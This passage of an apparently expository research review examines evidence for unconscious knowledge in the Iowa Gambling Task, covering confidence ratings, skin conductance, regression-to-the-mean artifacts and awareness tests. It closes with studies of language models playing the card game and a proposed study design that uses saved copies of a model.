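| 3 | Chance | Above chance | 0.62 | Chance | Chance | 0.42 |
| 4 | Chance | Above chance | 0.85 | Chance | Chance | 0.66 |
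| 5 | Chance | Above chance | Significant | Chance | Chance | 0.76 |

With a slope of 1.07, an area larger by 0.1 went with about two more good cards in the block. The relationship was significant in every block except the second in both studies. Very few players both chose well and gave confidence ratings that failed to separate good choices from bad ones. Zapata and colleagues conclude that awareness is necessary but not sufficient for good play.

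The results count against the idea that many players choose well with no awareness of it. But they don't establish that awareness is necessary, because there was little sign of learning: average play never rose above chance in any block of either study. Some individuals did well, but if all 47 players had chosen at random, about three would still have taken 14 or more good cards in a given block.

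The slopes are also less informative than they look. Imagine players who each prefer one deck for no good reason. In a block of 20 choices, each player takes 14 cards from the favourite and rates each choice 4, then takes two from each of the other decks and rates those choices 1. A player whose favourite is C makes 16 good choices and has an area of 0.94, while one whose favourite is B makes four and has an area of 0.06. None of these players knows which decks make money, but if their favourites are spread evenly over the four decks, the slope across the group is about 0.69, well within the range that Zapata and colleagues found.

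People generally choose what they feel confident about, so whoever happens to favour a good deck will score well on both measures. The first block suggests that something like this happened, because the relationship was strong there even though players had barely begun to learn and the group as a whole showed no sign of knowing the good decks. Replicating the slope in the laboratory doesn't rule this out, because arbitrary favourites would produce it again.

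Zapata and colleagues used the designers' standard. In the laboratory, the area in the first block was significantly below 0.5, so players were more confident in A and B. Many of these players may have been right about everything they had seen so far, even though the result looks like poor self-knowledge.

The average area is better evidence of awareness than the slopes because it would be 0.5 if players favoured decks arbitrarily. In the online study, it was above chance in the last three blocks, although the fifth-block result depends on a one-sided test (p = 0.036). In the laboratory study, it never rose above chance. Both studies show that confidence and good choices go together, but only the online study shows that players' confidence tracked the good decks.

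The researchers also excluded nearly a third of the online players, most of them for giving the same rating on more than 85 per cent of the cards. That is reasonable if those players weren't paying attention, but someone who chose well with no idea which choices were good might also give the same rating every time. The rule could therefore remove the people who would count against the conclusion. Zapata and colleagues repeated the online analysis with everyone included and report that the results didn't change, which mostly answers this worry.

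A harder problem is that the measure works worst for the best players. Someone who takes all 20 cards from C and D has no bad choices to compare with the good ones, so the area is undefined unless the researcher adds a correction. With 19 good choices, the area depends entirely on how the rating of the one bad choice compares with the others. These players matter most to the question of whether people can choose well without awareness.

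The opposite pattern, a large area with mediocre choices, was more common, especially online. Zapata and colleagues compare these players to the ventromedial patients who could name the bad decks and kept choosing them. Exploration would produce the same scores, because a player who samples deck A to see whether it has improved, and honestly rates that choice 1, lowers the share of good choices while raising the area.

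Ratings may affect what players learn, too. Zapata and colleagues say ratings don't encourage learning during the task, but their players had to judge their own choice 100 times, and neither study included a group that played without ratings, which would be easy to add. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that evidence for unconscious influence is only as good as the measure of what people know about their own knowledge. They still think gaps between people's knowledge and their awareness of it are likely, given how the mind is built. To find such a gap in the card game, researchers would first need a version that most people learn to play well. They could then use no-loss bets on some of the cards, judge each choice by what the player has seen, and ask about the decks only at the end.

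## Reading a bodily signal as a sign of knowledge

Bets and confidence ratings still require players to judge their own choices, but skin conductance doesn't. Researchers can record it before every card without interrupting the game, and players don't have to be candid about their skin responses or even notice them. The Iowa group therefore seemed to have a third measure, alongside choices and reports, that could detect what players had learned before they could report it.

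The group first used this measure in 1996, on seven patients with frontal damage and 12 healthy people. According to Dunn and colleagues, only the healthy players developed responses before picking a card, and these were larger before cards from decks A and B. The 1997 experiment added the questions about what players knew.

For these anticipatory responses to be evidence of unreported knowledge that guides choices, four things have to be true:

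1. The responses reliably differ between the good and bad decks.
2. The difference appears before players can report anything that would explain it.
3. The difference reflects how good or bad the decks are, and not some other feature of them.
4. The responses influence which deck the player picks.

### Do the responses differ between decks?

Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined results from healthy players in two meta-analyses. Across 15 studies with 1,147 people, anticipatory responses correlated with good play at 0.22. Only eight studies, with 678 people, made it possible to directly compare responses before good and bad decks. Responses were larger before the bad decks, but the effect was small, equivalent to a correlation of 0.10 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.16). Squaring these correlations shows that they account for about 5 per cent and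 1 per cent of the variation.

Even the 0.10 depends partly on two experiments by Wagar and Dixon, with 12 people each, which found correlations of 0.73 and 0.77. Without them, the average of the other six studies, weighted by size, is about 0.08, with a confidence interval that starts at roughly zero. Most of the remaining evidence comes from one Italian study of 445 people, which found 0.09. The other five average about 0.06.

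Simonovic and colleagues suspect publication bias, because small studies tended to report larger differences. They estimate that 26 unpublished studies with null results would be enough to make the difference between decks non-significant. But crude measurement may also have hidden part of a real effect. For example, laboratories measured the response over different periods, and only two reported controlling room temperature, which can affect skin conductance.

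Dunn and colleagues concluded in 2006 that other laboratories had done little to replicate the key result. But it isn't always clear what counts as a replication. Dunn and colleagues say an experiment by Suzuki with 40 Japanese students found larger responses before the risky decks, while Simonovic and colleagues list it among the studies that found no difference.

Averaging responses over the whole game can also mislead. Dunn and colleagues point out that players take most of their bad cards early, when everything is new, so larger responses before those cards may only reflect novelty. Suppose a player's response is 1.0 before every card in the first half of the game and 0.5 before every card in the second. The player takes 30 bad and 20 good cards in the first half, then 10 bad and 40 good. The average response is 0.88 before bad cards and 0.67 before good ones, although the player never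 responded differently to the two kinds of deck.

A player who learned nothing and took 25 good and 25 bad cards in each half would show no difference. Fading responses could therefore also produce a correlation between the size of the difference and good play. It's unclear how much responses fade. Fernie and Tunney found no significant change in anticipatory responses over the game, but *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports that responses to outcomes decreased over 200 trials in one of its two studies. Researchers could avoid the problem by comparing good and bad cards from the same part of the game.

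### Do they appear before knowledge?

Maia and McClelland didn't record skin conductance, so Fernie and Tunney repeated their experiment with electrodes on two fingers of each player's left hand. The 32 players were mostly postgraduates. Half answered the general questions from 1997, and half answered the specific ones from 2004.

Before each choice, players saw an on-screen instruction to consider which deck they wanted, and they couldn't pick a card for five seconds. Fernie and Tunney counted skin conductance during this wait as anticipatory. After the choice, the computer played a man shouting "Yippee!" for wins and "Doh!" for losses, and these sounds marked the events on the recording.

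Most players had enough knowledge to choose well by about card 40. Fernie and Tunney split each of these players' games at the point where the player showed this knowledge. Before that point, players did not significantly prefer the good decks, and their anticipatory responses did not differ significantly between good and bad decks. Afterwards, they clearly preferred the good decks. Fernie and Tunney therefore found no evidence for the early good choices or the early bodily signal that the Iowa group had reported.

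However, the anticipatory responses did not differ after that point either, even though players now knew which decks were worse. An experiment that never detects the signal can't show whether it comes before or after knowledge. The signal may have been absent, or the recording may have missed it. Fernie and Tunney acknowledge that a null result is hard to interpret and that they measured only skin conductance, not other signals such as heart rate. Their result is better evidence that people can learn to play well without a detectable anticipatory difference.

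In two experiments that did find the signal, it came too late to explain why players' choices first improved. Fernie and Tunney describe one by Gutbrod and colleagues, in which healthy players were choosing well long before their anticipatory responses differed between decks. Simonovic and colleagues mention the other, by Hinson and colleagues, in which the responses appeared only after players were already doing well.

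Responses to losses may have come before knowledge. Fernie and Tunney report larger responses to losses from the bad decks before players showed knowledge, and suggest these could be the first stage of forming a somatic marker. But their significant comparison is between losses from the bad decks before and after that point, not between losses from the bad and good decks beforehand. A direct comparison of the decks would still be hard to interpret, because losing $1,250 is more startling than losing $250 even for someone who has learned nothing about them. The players who never showed knowledge did not have this pattern, but there were only five of them.

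### Do they reflect the value of the decks?

In the original game, the decks that lose money also have the larger wins and losses. A larger response before a card from A or B could therefore mean "this deck is bad" or just "something big may happen". Tomb and colleagues separated these possibilities in 2002 by changing the payoffs so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Dunn and colleagues describe the results:

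| | Original game | Altered game |
|---|---|---|
| Decks with larger wins and losses | Bad decks | Good decks |
| Larger response expected if it signals a bad deck | Before bad decks | Before bad decks |
| Larger response expected if it reflects the size of the wins and losses | Before bad decks | Before good decks |
| Larger response found | Before bad decks | Before good decks |

Players mostly chose the good decks in both games, so they could evidently tell which decks were better. But their skin conductance followed the size of the possible wins and losses.

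One of the Iowa group's two replies was that somatic markers can be positive as well as negative, so the larger responses in the altered game may have marked the good decks as attractive. This fits Damasio's theory, which had always included markers that work as incentives, but it makes the original result harder to explain. In the original game, the bad decks lose as much on average as the good decks earn. If good and bad prospects raise skin conductance equally, the two kinds of deck should produce similar responses. If bad prospects raise it more, the original result makes sense but the altered game's result is harder to explain. The size of the wins and losses explains both results without further assumptions.

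Skin conductance can't settle whether a marker is positive or negative, because it is poor at distinguishing pleasant from unpleasant states. Dunn and colleagues suggest recording other signals as well, such as facial muscle activity.

The other reply was that the larger responses before the good decks may have been an unconscious warning of a large loss, which players overrode because they consciously judged those decks to be good overall. That is plausible, but if so, the signal can reflect the risk of a single large loss rather than what the deck earns in the long run, and players in the altered game did well by ignoring it.

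Another way to separate value from size is to keep the payoffs and change the goal. *Go for broke* (Russo, 2017) describes a version in which players try to lose money, so A and B become the right decks. If the signal marks bad choices, it should now appear before cards from C and D, but if it reflects the size of the wins and losses, it should still be larger before A and B. Players learned to choose well in both versions, but anticipatory skin conductance had no consistent effect on how often they chose the wrong decks. This result doesn't support the idea that the signal steers people away from whichever decks are bad for their goal, though it doesn't prove the explanation based on size either.

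### Do they guide the choice?

Even a signal that reliably reflected the decks' value might have no influence on the choice. A player who already knows that deck B is bad may tense up before taking a card from it because of that knowledge. Or the player may choose B first and then tense up while waiting for the result. Dunn and colleagues cite an experiment in which monkeys played a simpler version of the game. The monkeys' skin conductance responses were linked to expecting a reward after they had chosen.

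Measuring skin conductance in the five seconds before a player picks a card doesn't rule this out in people. The response typically starts one to three seconds after its trigger, and a player may settle on a deck well before touching it.

Another problem is that researchers assign each response to the deck the player finally picks, even though players can think about several decks before choosing. Suppose a player considers deck B, feels uneasy and takes a card from deck C instead. The marker has worked as it is supposed to, but the researcher records the response as coming before a good choice. The responses recorded before bad choices come from occasions when any warning failed, so larger responses before bad choices don't directly measure warnings that helped. Tracking the player's eyes might at least show which deck the player was looking at when the response began.

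The correlation of 0.22 between anticipatory responses and good play doesn't show whether one causes the other. Simonovic and colleagues say that the responses may accompany good play without causing it. But Duplessis (2025) cites their meta-analysis as showing that the response "exerts a small to moderate influence on decision-making", a causal claim that the correlation can't support.

Comparisons of good and poor players have also given mixed results. Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment by Crone and colleagues with 96 students, in which only the best-performing third had larger responses before choosing from bad decks. The middle third learned to choose well without them. The best players may also have known the most about the decks, so their knowledge could explain both their choices and their responses. In *Does autonomic arousal distinguish good and bad decision-making*, Jenkinson,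 Baker and colleagues tested 41 people and found a borderline difference in responses between decks (p = 0.051), which did not vary significantly between good and poor players. The difference appeared with play money but not with real money, although nobody in either group could keep their winnings.

The Iowa group's best argument that the bodily signal influences choices comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Bechara and colleagues point out that even patients who know which decks are bad don't produce the signal. This is a good objection to the idea that conscious knowledge is enough to produce it. But it doesn't show that the missing signal caused the patients' bad choices, because the same injury may have caused both.

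Maia and McClelland (2005) explain how damage to the ventromedial cortex could both remove a patient's anticipatory response and lead to poor choices, even if the response never influenced anyone's choices. The ventromedial cortex sends one set of connections to brain regions that control bodily reactions and another to the striatum, a deeper structure that can guide actions directly. Damage could disrupt both. Research on the amygdala, another region involved in emotion, had already found that separate parts of it control bodily reactions and learned actions, but researchers had not yet tested whether the same is true within the ventromedial cortex.

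A more direct test is to see whether people play worse when their brains receive less feedback from the body. The studies that Dunn and colleagues review give little support to this prediction:

- Six patients with pure autonomic failure, whose bodies no longer produce normal autonomic responses, chose more good cards than healthy people did.
- Patients with spinal cord damage at the neck played about as well as healthy people.
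- Twenty patients with peripheral neuropathy, which reduces signals from the body to the brain, were mildly impaired, but the Iowa group had published this result only in conference abstracts.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that these patients still had other feedback, such as from the face or hormones, or that their brains simulated the bodily change through the "as if" loop. Both replies fit the theory. But if a marker can work without a measurable change in the body, a missing skin conductance response is weaker evidence that the marker is missing, including in the ventromedial patients.

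Changing the signal itself would be a better test than comparing people who have it with people who don't. The closest attempt used epilepsy patients whose implants stimulated the vagus nerve, a major route from the body to the brain. Each patient played once with covert stimulation and once without. They moved from the bad decks to the good ones during the game with stimulation and the other way without it, though their overall performance didn't differ. The shift suggests that bodily feedback can affect choices. It doesn't show that the anticipatory responses in healthy players do so, since stimulating a nerve may have effects that those responses don't.

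A researcher who takes an internal signal as evidence of hidden knowledge should therefore vary what the signal is thought to represent while holding fixed whatever usually accompanies it, and then change the signal to see whether the choice changes too. The same tests apply when a probe (a simple classifier trained to read information from a language model's internal activations) finds information that the model doesn't report. The probe may only be detecting something that tends to accompany that information, and even if the information is there, the model may not be using it.

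## Drawing a conclusion when choices and reports disagree

A researcher who has scored a subject's choices and reports, whether with questions, bets or ratings, will find one of four patterns:

| Choices show knowledge | Reports show knowledge | What the pattern supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The subject has the knowledge and can report it | Whether that knowledge guided the choices |
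| Yes | No | The subject may have knowledge that it can't or won't report | Whether the report test missed something, or the choices needed less knowledge than they seem to |
| No | Yes | The subject has the knowledge but doesn't act on it | Whether the subject is exploring, bored or unable to act on it |
| No | No | The subject may know nothing | Whether both measures missed something |

If choices show knowledge but reports don't, the conclusion depends partly on a failure to find that knowledge in the reports, as the 1997 claim about healthy players did. The ventromedial patients who could name the bad decks but kept choosing from them showed knowledge only in their reports.

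### When a report test finds nothing

Claims of unconscious knowledge usually rest on a report score that isn't significantly above chance. People with no knowledge could easily get such a score, but people with a little knowledge often could too, especially in a small experiment.

Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, reviewed 73 studies of contextual cuing, a task in which people look for a letter T among several Ls and report which way it points. Some layouts repeat, and people gradually find the T faster in these than in new ones. Afterwards they try to tell repeated layouts from new ones, or guess where a missing T would be. They usually don't do significantly better than chance, and researchers have taken this to mean that the learning was unconscious.

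The studies contained 181 analyses of such tests, and 21.5 per cent were significant. If nobody had any awareness, the figure should have been about 5 per cent at most. In the 96 analyses with enough detail to calculate an effect size, people scored 0.31 standard deviations above chance on average. An experiment needs 84 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small with the usual two-sided test. The median sample was 16 people, which gives a chance of about 21 per cent. So if people in all the experiments had this small amount of awareness, about a fifth of the tests would have detected it, which is almost exactly the proportion that were significant.

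Suppose a researcher starts by thinking it equally likely that people have this much awareness or none. With 16 people, a non-significant result will occur 79 per cent of the time if they are aware and 95 per cent of the time if they aren't. Such a result should therefore raise the researcher's probability that they are unaware only from 50 to 55 per cent. With 84 people, it would raise it to 83 per cent.

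The true effect may be smaller than 0.31, because many researchers reported their non-significant results in too little detail for Vadillo and colleagues to include them. But the average effect was still 0.16 when Vadillo and colleagues left out every significant test. Tests with more trials were also more likely to be significant, which suggests that the shorter tests failed to detect real awareness.

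Vadillo and colleagues conclude that the learning was conscious, which goes a little further than their evidence. People could recognise a few layouts and still have learned others unconsciously. Vadillo and colleagues did show that conscious knowledge might be enough. Simulated people who recognised two of the 12 repeated layouts and guessed at the rest produced an effect of only 0.44. The faster searches look like much stronger evidence of learning, but researchers measure them over hundreds of trials, whereas a recognition test often has about 24. The Iowa game has a similar imbalance, with 100 choices and only nine rounds of questions. The noisier measure will miss knowledge more often, even if both measures draw on the same knowledge.

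A nonsignificant correlation between performance and reports is equally hard to interpret. In one of the experiments, the correlation was 0.42, with a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.77.

Bayesian tests can provide evidence that people have no awareness. Here, a Bayes factor is the probability of the data if people are aware, divided by the probability of the data if they are not. Most of the Bayes factors that Vadillo and colleagues calculated favoured no awareness, but none did so by as much as ten to one. Some strongly favoured awareness. The samples were too small to provide strong evidence for no awareness. Under the researchers' default assumptions, 16 people scoring exactly at chance would favour no awareness by only about four to one, and reaching ten to one would take more than 120 such people.

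The assumed size of the effect also matters. The default assumption is that, if there is an effect, the odds are even that it is larger than about 0.7. A small sample can therefore favour "no awareness" over an effect that large when the real effect is 0.3. Researchers should assume an effect size that matches the amount of awareness they expect, and test enough people to detect it. Some now plan for small effects. In *Implicit and explicit learning of socio-emotional information in a dynamic interaction*, the researchers calculated that they needed 97 people to detect an effect of 0.3, and enrolled 115.

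### Selecting the "unaware" subjects

If a group shows some awareness on average, researchers can't establish unconscious knowledge by selecting only the people who scored at or below chance on the report test and finding that they still perform well. A simple example shows why.

Suppose each subject has one store of knowledge, K, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 across subjects, where zero means no useful knowledge. The choice score is K plus noise with a mean of zero. The report score is K plus separate noise with a mean of zero and a variance of 3. Report scores therefore have a mean of 1, a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.

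A report score of zero is half a standard deviation below the mean, and about 31 per cent of subjects score zero or less. Their average report score is −1.28. But only a quarter of the variance in report scores comes from K, so these subjects' average K is only a quarter as far below its mean:

1 + ¼ × (−1.28 − 1) ≈ 0.43

The noise in their choices still averages zero, so their mean choice score is also about 0.43. Their report and choice scores both depend on the same store of knowledge. But a researcher would see people who apparently know nothing choose better than chance, and might infer a second store of knowledge that they can't report.

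The selected subjects know less than the others, but most of them were also unlucky on the report test. About two-thirds have a K above zero. Their bad luck would not carry over to a second report test, so their average would rise from −1.28 to 0.43, the same as their choice score.

This is regression to the mean. People with an extreme score on one measure tend to have a less extreme score on another, unless the two are perfectly correlated. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, traced the practice of selecting "unaware" people or trials back more than a century and showed that regression undermines it. He imagines an awareness test no better than a coin toss. The people who "fail" it will perform as well as everyone else on the task, so the researcher will think they have unconscious knowledge.

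Shanks also checked the prediction about retesting, using data from 40 people who had done a contextual cuing task. They had to guess which quarter of the screen contained a missing T, so chance was 25 per cent. In the first half of this guessing test, 14 people scored 25 per cent or less. In the cuing task, those 14 had still found the T 116 milliseconds faster in repeated layouts than in new ones, compared with 81 milliseconds for the whole group. Their average score rose by 8 percentage points in the second half of the guessing test, while the scores of people who had done well in the first half fell by about the same amount. Regression to the mean predicts both changes, whereas practice wouldn't explain the fall.

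Shanks slightly overstates the case in saying that the selected people must perform above chance for purely statistical reasons. They must be closer to the group's average on performance than on reports, but whether they perform above chance depends on how reliable the report test is. If the noise in the example had a variance of one-third instead of 3, only 19 per cent of subjects would score zero or less on the report test, and their mean choice score would be about 0.23 below chance.

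Shanks's argument doesn't show that nobody has unconscious knowledge, either. When he simulated a group in which half the people had it, selection produced the same kind of result, so researchers can't use this method to tell such a group from one in which nobody has it.

The 1997 card experiment has a version of this problem. The Iowa group used players' reports to decide which choices belonged to the pre-hunch period, then looked for good choices within it. If the questions were slow to detect a player's first hunch, the player made some of the choices in that period after forming it.

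Researchers have proposed several ways around the problem:

- **Test twice.** Shanks recommends selecting people with one report test and measuring their awareness with another, so that bad luck on the first doesn't carry over.
- **Simulate the error.** Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023), in *Progressing, not regressing*, accept Shanks's criticism and propose a statistical correction. They estimate how large an effect aware people could produce after noise has misclassified them as unaware, then ask whether the observed effect is larger.
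- **Keep everyone.** A researcher can fit a line relating performance to awareness and read off the performance expected at zero awareness.

Noise also distorts the results of fitting a line. In the example with one store, the line predicts a choice score of 0.75 at a report score of zero, which looks even more like unconscious knowledge than the result of selection does.

Testing twice would also show how reliable the report test is, but low reliability can be hard to interpret. Yaron and colleagues found acceptable reliability in only four of 18 experiments. They point out, though, that a group of completely unaware people would also give unreliable scores, because their scores would differ only by luck.

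### Measures that move in opposite directions

Researchers still use selection. A 2025 set of recommendations by 32 researchers allowed it but warned about measurement error. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues, 2026) recommends abandoning it and looking instead for changes that push performance and awareness in opposite directions, which the paper calls a double dissociation.

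In one kind of experiment, a shape flashes briefly before a second shape that masks it, and people respond to the second one. The first shape speeds up their responses if it matches the second and slows them down if it doesn't. In some conditions, lengthening the gap between the shapes makes the first one harder to identify but increases its effect on response times. This couldn't happen if both measures simply rose with the same knowledge. The argument doesn't require showing that people are completely unaware of the first shape.

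In the card game, a researcher would need a change that improved players' choices while making their reports worse. Even that could have an ordinary explanation. Late in a long game, players might choose better because they had stopped exploring, and answer worse because they were bored with the questions. The result would show that choices and reports don't depend on exactly the same things, but boredom could account for the difference.

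### Could report, would suffice, did cause

Even when choices and reports agree, there are three claims to separate:

- The player could report the knowledge.
- The knowledge would be enough to produce the choices if the player used it.
- The knowledge caused the choices.

Maia and McClelland showed that players could report enough knowledge to explain their good choices, but they wrote that whether players used that knowledge "remains an open question". Players might consult what they consciously know and then pick a card. Or one store of knowledge might separately produce both their choices and their answers, as K does in the example. Or choices and conscious knowledge might come from partly separate mechanisms, as the Iowa group proposed.

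The ventromedial patients show that a person can know enough to choose well without using that knowledge, but their injury may have damaged a link between knowledge and choice that works in healthy players.

Two critics, Ogilvie and Carruthers, suggested that players in the 2004 study might have based their ratings on feelings about the decks that they noticed only when the experimenter asked. The ratings could then be accurate even though the knowledge they express played no part in the choices. Shanks and Newell, in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, concede that this is hard to rule out. They propose checking whether choices correlate better with verbal reports or with bodily signals. This comparison would be useful but inconclusive, because reports could correlate better only because they measure whatever drives the choices with less noise.

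Changing what a person knows is a more direct test. Shanks and Newell say that a reportable belief caused an action if the action would not have happened without it. For example, if someone tells you that a light switch is disconnected, you stop pressing it. When Stocco and Fum told students that the decks had swapped, the students changed most of their choices, so conscious information can guide play in the card game. It is less clear whether conscious information was guiding those students before the announcement.

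Shanks and Newell's test can also miss a causal role for awareness or wrongly suggest one. If a player's conscious knowledge and unconscious preference both favour deck C, removing the conscious knowledge might change nothing, even though the player had been using it. And a distraction that prevents awareness may also prevent learning of any kind. Shanks and Newell cite many conditioning experiments in which learned responses disappear when people aren't aware of what predicts what, but those results support a causal role for awareness only if the manipulation left other learning intact.

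### Newell and Shanks and their critics

In their 2014 review, Newell and Shanks also looked beyond the Iowa game at how people combine several pieces of evidence, whether distraction improves complex decisions, and whether unnoticed cues influence behaviour. They found little convincing evidence of unconscious influence in any of these areas.

Some of their best evidence comes from doctors. When experts say how much weight they give each piece of information, their answers often match their decisions poorly. But in one experiment, doctors saw 12 charts of how different doctors had weighed the evidence, and picked the three they thought closest to how they had weighed it themselves. They included their own chart 48 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, even though it was based on decisions they had made ten months earlier. They evidently had some insight that asking for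 numbers hadn't revealed.

Dijksterhuis and colleagues said the review, which had criticised their work, was selective and had no theory of where conscious thoughts come from. They had reported that 60 per cent of people chose the best of several cars after a distracting task, compared with 25 per cent after careful thought. Shanks and Newell replied that a later experiment, set up to favour this effect, hadn't found it. They also argued that every conscious state is a brain state, so a conscious decision needs no mysterious source. That argument seems right, but it doesn't show which brain processes a person can report.

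The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Several critics would assume that a decision is unconscious until someone shows otherwise, while Shanks and Newell assume the reverse. Neither assumption can replace evidence. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, took a more moderate position. They agreed that research hadn't established an intelligent unconscious, but worried that readers would conclude that there are no unconscious influences at all. Weak evidence for unconscious influences doesn't show that there are none, just as a non-significant awareness test doesn't show that participants lacked the knowledge.

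### The best cases for unconscious influence

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case that people often misidentify the causes of their behaviour and are rarely better at explaining it than an outside observer. In one of their experiments, people chose between four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they mentioned its quality and denied that its position had mattered.

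Newell and Shanks offer a simple explanation that earlier critics had proposed. People looked at the stockings from left to right. If they preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before, they would end up with the last. People who said they chose for quality would then be answering honestly, and position would matter only because it set the order. Similarly, someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one isn't unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

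This is plausible, but nobody asked the people whether they had compared the pairs this way. Even if they had, they were wrong to deny that position mattered, since a different order would have led them to a different pair. The philosopher Louise Antony objects that the experiment invites made-up reasons, because identical stockings offer no real ones. She is probably right that people explain themselves better when they have a reason. Later research also found that people predict their own responses better than observers do, contrary to Nisbett and Wilson's stronger claim. The experiment is still good evidence that people can be wrong about what caused a choice, but it isn't evidence of unreported knowledge, because the stockings had no differences for people to know about.

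In another commentary on Newell and Shanks's review, Géraldine Coppin described patients with amnesia who had chosen between things they liked about equally. They later couldn't remember choosing, but they liked the things they had chosen more than before and the things they had rejected less. A forgotten decision had clearly influenced them. Newell and Shanks would say that the patients' present preferences could still be conscious, just as a person may choose spinach because it is healthy without remembering who told them so.

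Blindsight is harder to explain this way. Newell and Shanks argue that these patients may have weak visual experience, which a choice between "seen" and "not seen" doesn't capture. Berit Brogaard and colleagues reply that some patients get better at telling wavelengths of light apart with training, yet still report little or no visual experience. If visual experience explained their performance, it should have become stronger as they improved. This is a good argument as long as the rating scale could have detected a small increase.

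More recent results are mixed. Yaron and colleagues describe a series of reports of complex unconscious processing, followed by a wave of failed replications. *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness* (2025) also reports a null result in trials where people said they had seen nothing. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain this result, because it tends to create false effects in such trials. Low statistical power could still explain it.

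*Predictions from masked motion with and without obstacles* (2020) examined whether people could use motion they didn't consciously see to anticipate what came next. The analysis kept everyone, including nine people who did better than chance on the awareness test, and estimated an effect of about 46 milliseconds at zero awareness. Noise in the awareness test can inflate such an estimate, but only if more aware people show larger effects. Here they tended to show smaller ones, although that trend wasn't significant. The result is therefore one of the better candidates for an effect without awareness. A larger replication with a longer awareness test would be a good way to check it.

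## Comparing what language models do with what they say

Asking a person questions during the card game can affect how they play afterward. Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model, but they have other reasons to distrust both its choices and its reports.

### How a model differs from a human player

During a game, a chat model's only record of earlier draws is usually the text that a program sends it each time. After 30 draws, the program can save that text, send it to 50 copies of the model with a question added, and then continue the original game without the question. Answering may still affect the copies, since a copy that has to rate four decks may work out their averages for the first time. But the answers can't influence the next draw in the original game, so this method avoids the worry people had about the 2004 questionnaire, that it changed how participants played.

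Researchers can also edit the record, for example by deleting one large loss. They can read and alter the model's internal activations if its developer has published the parameters.

A model's reports about itself are harder to interpret than a person's. Developers train models on how to talk about themselves, so a model's denial that it prefers one deck may only repeat a kind of answer that training rewarded. Training data probably also includes descriptions of the Iowa Gambling Task, so a model may treat the decks with the larger wins as bad before it has drawn a card from them.

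A single reply is weak evidence of what a model knows, because a model's answers also depend on wording and chance. Most models pick each word partly at random, so two copies of the same model can answer the same question differently. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* tested a very small model on a choice between a blue and a red path, and found that the model already preferred blue 65 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on how the prompt was phrased.

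### Language models on the card game

To compare models with people, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, had five models and 120 people play 80 rounds. To make the game harder to recognise, they turned the decks into treasure chests and changed the payoffs. These were the shares of choices from the two good decks in the last ten rounds:

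| Player | Deck C | Deck D | Both good decks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.3% | 29.4% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 44.3% | 71.1% |
| o4-mini | 80.3% | 15.3% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.9% | 56.6% | 96.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 87.9% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.9% | 39.3% | 97.3% |

All five models did significantly better than the people over the whole game. Some of this advantage may come from the prompts, which gave each model a complete list of its earlier choices, wins and penalties, whereas people saw each result once and had to remember it. The prompts also kept the usual hint that some options are worse than others and that a player can win by avoiding them, so the new wording may not have disguised the game very well.

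Running Claude 120 times gives 120 games but only one subject. A tiny p-value therefore shows that Claude would probably behave the same way again, but it doesn't show that language models in general would.

Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration*, took more care with labels, replacing the deck names with random three-letter strings and varying which string went with which payoffs. They compared 1,763 students with three models, each run 48 times with written reasoning and 48 times without. The better models earned more than the students as a whole and about as much as the best 48 students. However, the researchers excluded conditions in which a model kept repeating a pattern without adapting, which makes the models look better.

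The two studies disagree about how well language models use past results. In the learning model that Li and colleagues fitted, an outcome loses some of its weight every round. Their average estimate for people is that an outcome keeps only about 3 per cent of its weight after ten rounds, while their estimate for DeepSeek-R1 is about 80 per cent. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that people carried past results forward better than language models did. The studies used different language models, prompts and payoffs, so it is hard to say why their findings differ.

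Neither comparison tests for a dissociation, because the results cover choices and earnings, not what the models could report about the decks. Li and colleagues asked for a written reason before every choice, which would make about 48,000 reasons across the five models. Scoring these reasons would be worthwhile, but they aren't an independent measure of what the models can report, because each model writes its choice straight after its reason, so the two will tend to agree.

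*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) comes closer because it examines both how a model describes its options and which one it picks. The model read about earlier travellers who had been hurt on the blue path and safe on the red one. The researchers then added an emotion-related pattern to the model's activations, as a rough analogue of a somatic marker. Choices changed only when the added pattern was strong enough to overcome the model's bias toward blue and toward whichever option came first. With a bias that large, a bad choice is weak evidence of whether the model had registered the danger. The model was also told these outcomes rather than having to learn them by drawing cards.

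### A card-game study with copies

A study designed to find a gap between choices and reports could use unfamiliar labels and two sets of payoffs:

| | Decks with larger wins | Decks with smaller wins |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | Win 70 per draw, lose 900 per ten draws (average −20) | Win 30 per draw, lose 100 per ten draws (average +20) |
| Game 2 | Win 70 per draw, lose 500 per ten draws (average +20) | Win 30 per draw, lose 500 per ten draws (average −20) |

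In each pair, one deck would have a single large loss in ten draws and the other several small ones. A model that has merely learned from its training data to avoid large wins will do well in the first game and badly in the second. It may also avoid a deck that has so far produced only wins, which would be an early sign that it is relying on its training data rather than on the draws.

After every ten draws, the program would save the game and send it to four groups of 20 copies of the model. The first group would choose the next card, and the second would name the one deck it would keep. The third would answer the open question from 1997, and the fourth would estimate what each deck pays. The original game would then continue without these answers. With 100 draws, that comes to 800 replies per game, or 40,000 for 50 games.

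This would also avoid the imbalance between choices and questions in the human studies, because researchers could compare 20 choices with 20 reports made after exactly the same history. The 20 copies share the luck of one game, so they are not independent players, and the statistics should count each game as one observation.

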